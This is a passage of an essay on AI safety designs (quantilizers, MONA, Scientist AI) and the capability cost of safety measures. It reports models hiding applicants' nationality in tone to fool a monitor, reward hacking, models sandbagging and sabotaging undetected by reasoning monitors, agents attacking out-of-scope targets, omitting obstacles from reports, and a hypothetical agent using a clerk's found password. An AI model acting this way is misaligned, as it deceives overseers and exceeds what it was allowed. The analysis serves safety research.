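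The risk can never be worse than this, even if the developers have no idea which plans are harmful. If *p*(*a*) is the base probability of an action and *c*(*a*) is the harm it would do, the quantilizer chooses each action it keeps with probability *p*(*a*)/*q*. Therefore:

expected harm = Σ *p*(*a*)/*q* × *c*(*a*), summed over the actions it keeps

≤ 1/*q* × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*), summed over all actions

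= 1/*q* × the expected harm of the base distribution

The second line adds back the actions the system discarded. This cannot lower the total, because harm is never negative. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is therefore at most 100 times as harmful, on average, as the clerks it learned from.

A developer can get the same kind of guarantee by having a language model draft 100 plans and picking the one with the highest score. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be if the model drafted only one.

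### Where the bound stops helping

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Suppose the real clerks would delete the invoices once in 100,000 times, but a model imitating them would do it once in 1,000. A quantilizer that uses this model as its base, with *q* = 0.01, might do it once in ten. The firm can check its records to see how often clerks have caused serious damage, but there are no such records for decisions that nobody has made before, such as how to run a company staffed by AI.

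Repeated decisions also reduce the safety margin. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, a firm that makes 250 such decisions a year has a 22% chance of at least one disaster. The problem is worse if the harm takes several steps. When the system quantilizes each of three steps separately with *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely (100³). Developers can avoid this by having the system choose among whole plans, but it would then have to commit to a plan before seeing how the early steps turned out.

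The main drawback of a quantilizer is that it can't do much that the base distribution doesn't already contain. If one in 100 of the clerks' plans would clear the backlog well, *q* = 0.01 is strict enough to find those plans, provided the score ranks them correctly. If only one in a million would, *q* has to be a millionth, and the bound on expected harm is then 10 disasters per decision, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer's usefulness therefore depends on how common good plans are compared with disastrous ones. For routine office work, good plans are probably far more common. Human attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis succeed so rarely that a quantilizer based on them would be useless.

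### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit planning instead. Their method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a response to the way reinforcement learning normally credits an early action for the rewards that follow it. A chess program learns to sacrifice a piece this way, but an agent can also learn to weaken a check now so that it can pass later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. It takes at least two steps, neither of which would earn the high reward alone.

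With MONA, developers reward each step separately. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and gives the reward straight away. Later outcomes don't affect that reward.

Suppose an accounts agent first summarises a dispute with a supplier and then recommends a settlement, which a manager scores. It can write a fair summary or one slanted to make its later recommendation look good. These are invented scores:

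| | Overseer's score for the summary | Manager's score for the settlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair summary | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Slanted summary | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the slanted summary because it has the higher total. When MONA trains the agent to write summaries, it compares only the fair summary's 0.8 with the slanted one's 0.7, so it favours the fair one. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the slant, as long as the slanted summary looks no better than the fair one.

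### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks. They used the same rewards for both methods in the two tasks that involved language models.

In the first task, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for each test that was correct, whether or not the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

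In the second task, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, the applicant's income was only a few hundred dollars above their expenses. The model described this favourably when the applicant was Welsh and as a cause for concern when they were English. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.

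The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third task was a simple grid game in which an agent pushes a block into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in. If the agent first uses one block to cover the camera's view, it can score with both. Agents trained to look further ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's judgements. The MONA agent then had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was a setting at which it did well and didn't cheat.

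These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. An agent that works for 16 hours takes far more steps, and the experiments don't show how well overseers would judge them.

### What MONA gives up

MONA stops helping if the overseer's approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the copy's score as the approval for the rewritten application. The model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite. A firm could make a similar mistake by using a prediction market to judge which summaries will lead to good outcomes. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet accordingly, and the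 overseer would unknowingly reward the trick.

The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and it cannot do serious damage. MONA removes only one source of bad incentives, so a model that learned to scheme from its training text might still do so.

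The biggest drawback is the loss of good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce such a move. If the second row of the table of invented scores described a brilliant negotiating strategy instead of a slanted summary, MONA would reject it for the same reason.

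An overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to think of it, so a MONA agent can still become better than people at a task. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. That advice may need revising, because agents are now far more capable and work on much longer tasks.

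### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would keep broad knowledge but have no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's *Research* divides agency into three parts: what a system can do in the world, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. LawZero plans to limit the first two and increase the third. Unlike the autonomy, generality and intelligence scheme described earlier, this division treats goals as a separate part that developers can remove.

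Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages.

First, Scientist AI's developers would relabel its training data. A language model trained on sentences like "We delivered 100 boxes" learns to produce similar ones, whether or not they are true. For Scientist AI, developers would rewrite that sentence as a fact about what somebody said, such as "The supplier claimed on 3 May to have delivered 100 boxes." They would use unattributed statements only for measurements, proofs and similar evidence, and for hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

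Next, they train a "Predictor" to estimate how likely statements are to be true. To assess the supplier's claim that 100 boxes arrived, it has to explain why the supplier made it. The claim may be true, or the supplier may be covering up a shortage. The Predictor weighs both explanations against the rest of the data, such as the warehouse's count, so it should learn how people lie without becoming deceptive itself.

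Finally, ordinary software passes questions to the Predictor and controls what happens to the answers. A guardrail in this software uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer. This might happen if a user asked which payments an auditor is least likely to check.

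Developers must never reward the Predictor during training for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a supplier will go bankrupt, customers hear of this and leave, and the supplier fails. Rewarding the forecast for coming true would teach the Predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it only on a fixed set of data about the past. Developers also may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. They can add later events to the data for a future version, but only as further evidence to explain.

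### The safety argument

A Predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues give this bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors that make about the same amount of error. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

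This bound has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee, which also multiplies a small starting risk by a limited factor. A developer chooses *q*, but nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which a random network is very unlikely to give. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harmful results. Both arguments are plausible, but the figures in the example are invented, and a *C* of a billion would make the bound useless.

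The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues set out what relabelling the data must achieve but not how to do it, and they acknowledge that it is hard to test from a system's behaviour whether its training met their requirement about consequences. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between Predictors. They also judge danger by what can be predicted from the training data, so a hazard that can't be predicted from that data would go unnoticed.

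### LawZero's progress

The safety argument is LawZero's main published result so far. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. It had not decided what it would eventually sell, but one possibility was a complete alternative to ChatGPT. The Canadian government has promised support, but The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for.

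In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio has also changed the research programme because AI is advancing faster than he expected. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he explains that LawZero now has shorter-term goals, including finding a way to train AI that doesn't almost systematically lead to reward hacking. MONA addresses a similar problem. No public test yet supports the claim that a Predictor could match leading language models in ability.

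### Turning a predictor into an agent

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that lists 1,000 possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make the firm a profit, carries out the best, and repeats the process from the new situation. The whole system would then pursue only profit, as an agent with that goal would, even though the Predictor itself would still have no goals.

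Bengio and colleagues accept this. They say their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent, and they leave the safety of that use for later work. LawZero is already researching such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger set of safeguards. It describes a system in which outside software receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. It also proposes adding independent checks to the Predictor's own.

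This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary agent because its goal is written in software that people can read and change, and the component that judges the risks has no reason to hide them. A firm could give the loop a list of forbidden outcomes and inspect every forecast behind a payment.

However, the loop has the same weakness as the filtered search for plans described earlier. If the Predictor wrongly rates a harmful plan as safe and very profitable, the loop will tend to choose it. Like a quantilizer, the software could pick at random from the best 1% of the plans that clerks might propose, after the Predictor has removed those it rates as harmful. That would limit both how far the loop could exploit a mistake and how good its plans could be.

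The objection therefore doesn't show that Scientist AI is pointless, but it raises the question of whether the safety argument covers a system that replaces a worker. The argument applies most directly to a system that answers questions, and replacing a worker usually means taking actions.

### Which work each design could take over

The designs give up different things, so they suit different parts of the accounts department. The table assumes that each works as its designers hope.

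| Design | What developers limit | Work it could take over | Work it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | Skills and knowledge | Matching invoices, posting payments | Disputes, odd figures, new taxes |
| Quantilizer | How hard it searches for the best action | Whatever clerks already do well fairly often | Problems that hardly any clerk would solve |
| MONA | Plans that an overseer can't follow | Most tasks, including disputes, if an overseer can judge each step | Work that depends on strategies nobody would approve in advance |
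| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Forecasting, explaining odd figures, recognising fraud | Deciding, negotiating and paying |

MONA probably leaves the least for the clerk to do. The agent needs the overseer's judgement while it is learning, but not every time it settles a bill. Supervisors already judge most office work step by step, so the firm might lose little by ruling out strategies they couldn't understand. A quantilizer could also handle many disputes, but the firm would not want to use it for decisions where even a rare disaster is unacceptable.

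Scientist AI is mainly a way to help people with their work, but it could still reduce the number of people a firm needs. In the earlier example, a narrow system took over the routine 80% of five clerks' work and left enough exceptions for one full-time clerk. If Scientist AI could identify the most likely cause of each mismatch and this halved the time she spent on exceptions, the firm would need her only half the week. She would still make the calls and approve the payments.

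In research, predictions can replace more of the work. When ten molecules failed in the drug company's laboratory, the project leader had to choose between several explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system can design experiments from probabilities alone, by calculating which test would best distinguish between theories. Scientist AI could then do much of the leader's thinking, and the leader's job would mostly be to approve the next round of experiments.

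Unlike the other designs, narrow systems can be allowed to search as hard as developers like, as with the chess engine described earlier. AlphaGo was a narrow system, and nobody needed to understand its 37th move beforehand. Developers can also let a molecule generator with no information about people search this hard, as long as someone checks the molecules. A quantilizer that chose from chemists' usual proposals would probably miss the best candidates, and MONA would discourage any that an overseer thought unpromising.

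Narrowness also protects against misuse, which these designs mostly don't. A MONA agent or a quantilizer with broad knowledge still retains whatever its training text contained about weapons and fraud, and a thief who copied the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. But these designs also leave a system with the knowledge about people that it needs to settle a dispute, a task at which narrow systems fail. A firm could use a narrow system for its invoices and a MONA agent for its disputes, but it would then be using a general model again, and the firm's safety would depend on how well somebody had judged that model's steps in training.

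## What safety measures have cost deployed models

A firm that uses a general model to settle its disputes gets a model that the developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training hardly narrows the model, so the effects of this training aren't direct evidence about narrow systems. But they show how much capability developers have given up to make real systems behave more safely, which is sometimes none.

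### The alignment tax on InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly. The contractors preferred the new model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

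However, the training made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and they wanted to avoid it because a high tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models.

The researchers reduced these losses by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on its old task while it learned the new one. This shrank the losses on every test, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on one test of common sense. It still scored lower on translation and on two reading tests. Adding the right amount of the original text removed the losses on the reading tests too, and the model's answers still scored almost as well as before. The researchers also tried penalising the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point, but this lost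 much more of the improvement in its answers and never fully restored the reading scores.

The training was cheap as well. It took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

Larger models seemed to lose less performance from safety training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that training with human feedback lowered small models' scores on many tests, while the two largest models did as well as before or better.

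InstructGPT's alignment tax may have been low partly because its training mostly made it more useful. It usually followed harmful instructions too, and when asked for toxic text, its output was far more toxic than GPT-3's. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, stops it from doing something a user wants.

### Refusals and reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this second kind of training weakens a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained an open model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of thinking in one version of the training data and a long chain of reasoning in the other. The researchers then tested the models on mathematics and science, and counted their harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

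| Model | Average accuracy in reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The 1,000 examples of brief thinking probably taught it to think briefly about everything. Training on the long refusals preserved most of the model's accuracy but only halved the harmful answers.

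The table also shows that the reasoning training reduced safety, more than tripling the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other reasoning models built from the same original model. Among the three, the models that scored higher on a science test gave harmful answers more often.

These results are less precise than they look. A third of the accuracy score comes from a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, where training on long refusals lowered accuracy from 40% to 30%, a difference of three questions. Some of the harmful questions were also mild, and one asks what the "f word" is in Spanish. After training on long refusals, the model still tried to answer this question but could no longer work out the word. In one of the other models, long refusals lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5%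 to 30.5%. This result is better described as damage than as a trade-off, because the model lost capability without becoming safer.

Researchers have since found ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports good results from merging models, which usually means averaging the weights from before and after the training, but says a slight loss remains. To avoid any loss of general ability, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes first teaching a model to reason about safety, then training it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that can be checked automatically.

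*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, suggests that reasoning can even improve safety. It compared how well 32 models resisted attempts to make them misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. But these were finished products from different developers, some of whom may have done more safety training. The comparison therefore shows that a model can be both safe and good at reasoning, but not how much, if at all, improving one weakens the other.

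The Huawei study also warns that distillation, one way to make a narrow system, may weaken safety training. A bookkeeping model distilled from a general one may therefore lack some of the general model's refusals as well as its knowledge of chemistry, and its developer would need to test for this.

### Keeping an ability from most users

Developers can also leave a model's abilities intact and restrict who may use them. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, with suitable tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

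The public version of Astra will check a company's code for security flaws and fix them. It refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the company planned to loosen these limits for defenders through a programme called Daybreak, so they could use the model to confirm flaws and analyse malicious software.

These refusals affect some users much more than others. A security team with fifty suspected flaws may need demonstrations to find out which ones are real, and a small firm outside the programme has to write them itself or use a weaker model. An accounts department would rarely make such a request, but it might notice OpenAI's extra safety checks, which the company warns sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, a user can review a paused action and let it continue, but when a firm's own software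 calls the model, the task stops. If an agent closing the books stopped at midnight, a clerk might not find out until morning. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

Anthropic also released one model under two names in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Refusals can affect users who have no interest in hacking. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on a medical benchmark, the model refused some of the questions, and OpenAI substituted answers from another Claude model, Opus 5.

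Unlike filtering the training data, restricting access leaves the ability in the model. When OpenAI ran Astra without its usual safeguards, the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Someone who stole the weights would have all of this ability, and someone who got past the refusals might have much of it. Refusals can also get weaker from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models it released in November were less resistant than earlier models to attempts to get past their refusals. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

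The advantage of this approach is that the developer can reverse it for a particular customer without training another model. Safer refusals also don't always make a model less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Persistence and permission

OpenAI planned to release a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but decided in September not to. The new model was better than the existing Astra at completing demanding tasks without help, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the task it was authorised to do without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

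Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh the new model's persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

A firm wants an agent that keeps trying but knows when to stop, and training that rewards finished work teaches it only to keep trying. For example, an accounts agent might be unable to download a bank statement because its password has expired. A lazy agent would report that it couldn't finish the job, but a persistent one might log in with a clerk's password it found in an old email.

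This may be the clearest example of a trade-off in a commercial model, because the same tendency could explain both the improvement and the problem. But the trade-off was between persistence and restraint, and OpenAI didn't find that the model misbehaved because it could do more kinds of work than its predecessor.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. The new Sol was less dependable than the Astra in this comparison, which was already on sale, so the release is not an example of a company choosing a more dependable model over a stronger one. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of the time in a safety test of computer use, compared with 2.4%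 for GPT-6 Astra. It tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Astra.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model, still behaved much better than GPT-6 Sol, which had failed 17.4% of the time in the computer-use test and tried to get around warnings 64.4% of the time. The new version was also better at the work.

### What happened to Astra next

OpenAI hoped to reuse the model underlying the shelved release by giving it more reinforcement learning and using it to create new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) ("OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns").

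On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) ("OpenAI presented the flagship models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol"). Customers who had hoped for a stronger Astra in October therefore faced only a short delay, of less than seven weeks.

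The wait did not solve every problem. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". An agent with this fault might tell a manager that the books were closed without mentioning that an invoice was still missing. Inaccurate reporting was also one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that even unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading as models improve.

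Users can also decide how persistent the model should be. OpenAI's guide for developers says that GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when it is unclear what the user wants. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes instructions in the guide that make the model continue on reasonable, reversible assumptions and check before it does anything destructive. A firm could let its agent guess which ledger an expense belongs in but require it to ask before paying anyone.

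### Conflicting rates of unauthorised action

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite order in its simulations. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so ordinary customers would not see these rates.

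Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI designed its test in response to a known incident, and training that prevents a repeat of that incident may not prevent other kinds of overreach. Astra may also have detected that it was being tested. Mowshowitz describes it as highly aware of evaluations, and a model that detects one test but not another could score very differently on the two. A firm can't tell from this evidence which model is more likely to exceed its permission.

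In another evaluation, AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its cyber filters, took the other two. These counts don't give a rate for each model, because one run can include several actions and a model with more runs has more opportunities.

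### Better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

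OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. If so, greater capability made the model less controllable even as its training made it better aligned. Writing fewer steps is faster but leaves less for a supervisor to check. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide its reasoning, and that Astra still seems to struggle to do so on complex tasks. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI hasn't justified some of its claims about what Astra can't do, including the claim that it can't hide messages in ordinary text.

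### A law or a few data points?

If greater capability always made models less safe, the most capable models should have the worst safety scores. The figures that OpenAI published for computer use show the reverse:

| Model | Score on computer tasks | Failures in safety test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 2.4% |

This is consistent with a trade-off. Developers' methods improve from one model to the next, but each model may still have to give up some persistence to gain restraint. Similarly, a new car can be faster and more fuel-efficient than one from 1990, even though driving either car faster uses more fuel.

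The table also includes only models that developers chose to release. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable but less well behaved than its predecessor, so its developer never released it to customers. If developers tend to withhold the models that show the trade-off most clearly, comparing released models will make it look weaker than it is.

The models also differ in their training data, size and safeguards, so no single difference can explain their scores. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, which published them when it launched Astra. The computer tasks come from an outside benchmark, but OpenAI designed the safety test itself, and AISI's results show how much the findings can change under an outside test.

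The experiment by Huang and colleagues is small but better designed to detect a trade-off, because all the models in their table came from the same original model. Developers could run a similar experiment with agents by making several copies of a model, varying how strongly they reward each copy for finishing difficult tasks, and comparing how much work each copy completes with how often it exceeds its permissions.

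Researchers could test the effect of generality by adding an equally capable and autonomous copy that only did bookkeeping. If it did as well as the general one at closing the accounts but used a clerk's password half as often, that would be direct evidence for the generality-alignment tradeoff.

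## Whether limited systems would be used, and would be enough

The fourth premise, that people would use limited systems and that limited systems would be enough, can fail in two ways. First, even if an experiment with copies of one model showed that an agent limited to bookkeeping is better behaved than an equally capable general one, an accounts department could still buy the general agent because it was cheaper or did more of the work. Second, even if every firm bought the limited agent, somebody else could build an AI that was neither limited nor aligned.

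### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky once proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He called this kind of system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He thought that even a very general tool would be far safer than an agent and still extremely useful.

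Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use tools will lose out to people who use agents. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, so firms that compete on speed have a strong reason to remove the person.

The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Something similar could happen to a clerk who approves 500 payments a day, nearly all of them correct. After a few months she may no longer read them carefully, and the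 firm would be paying for a check that catches very few errors.

Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a manager wants to approve payments above a certain amount herself, and a system has to work out that amount, which is somewhere between £0 and £10,000. From randomly chosen past payments, it would need roughly a thousand examples to find the limit to within about £10. If it can choose which payments to ask about, it can start at £5,000 and halve the range with each answer, so it needs only ten questions. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it learn from positions that no human game contained.

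Branwen accepts that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. He also thinks regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption, though he expects the pressure to use them to continue.

The argument about speed has held up well. Companies released many more agents in 2025 and 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says developers are interested in agents because they make business sense and users want them. The argument about learning is weaker as a case against tools, because much of the agency it describes is harmless. For example, a system can choose which payment to ask about without having permission to make one.

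Neither argument shows that narrow systems will become general. AlphaGo benefited greatly from agency and still only plays Go. A bookkeeping agent that paid invoices without asking for approval could likewise be as fast as the firm wanted and useless at everything else. To explain why firms would also want generality, we have to look at costs.

### When a specialist is cheaper

As in the earlier cost example, specialist systems are cheaper for a few tasks, and a general model is cheaper for many. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist system costs $1 million to build for each task, while a general model costs $500 million to build plus $0.1 million to adapt to each task. In millions of dollars, *n* tasks cost *n* with specialists and 500 + 0.1*n* with the general model. The two costs are equal when 0.9*n* = 500, or at about 556 tasks.

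A whole economy has many more than 556 kinds of task. But even a firm with a single task may prefer the general model, because the developer has already paid to build it. If the developer spreads the $500 million over 10,000 customers, each pays $50,000 plus $100,000 for the adaptation, still far less than $1 million.

Running costs can reverse this. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper promotes a chip for running language models, so the comparison may not be impartial. If the general model costs 2 cents per invoice and a specialist 0.1 cents, the specialist would have to process about 47 million invoices to recover the extra $0.9 million it cost to build and adapt. A payments company that handles a million invoices a day would recover that in about seven weeks, while a firm with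 100,000 a year would need more than four centuries.

*Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) found a similar break-even point in computer vision. It trained a separate model for each place where the model would be used. This multiplied the computation needed for training, but the resulting models could match larger general ones and ran four times faster, so after enough use they saved more computation than the extra training had required.

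Published estimates of the savings from small models range from very large to trivial. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) estimates that a small model for maritime intelligence would cut a yearly bill from $2.19 million to $8,400. However, the model was only 75% accurate, and the saving would be smaller if a person had to find and correct the other 25% of its answers. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases at $72 with its own small medical model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest saving is therefore $56, which is too little to affect a hospital's choice of how to diagnose 10,000 patients.

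The cheap specialized systems are often small general-purpose language models fine-tuned for one job. As noted earlier, such models are not necessarily narrow, which is a problem for the proposal.

### How specialists have fared

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a case in which a general model overtook a specialist. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, largely on its own collection of financial news and company filings. It beat general models such as GPT-3 at financial tasks but did worse outside finance. Then GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, outperformed it on financial tasks. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's greater size, more varied data and larger training budget.

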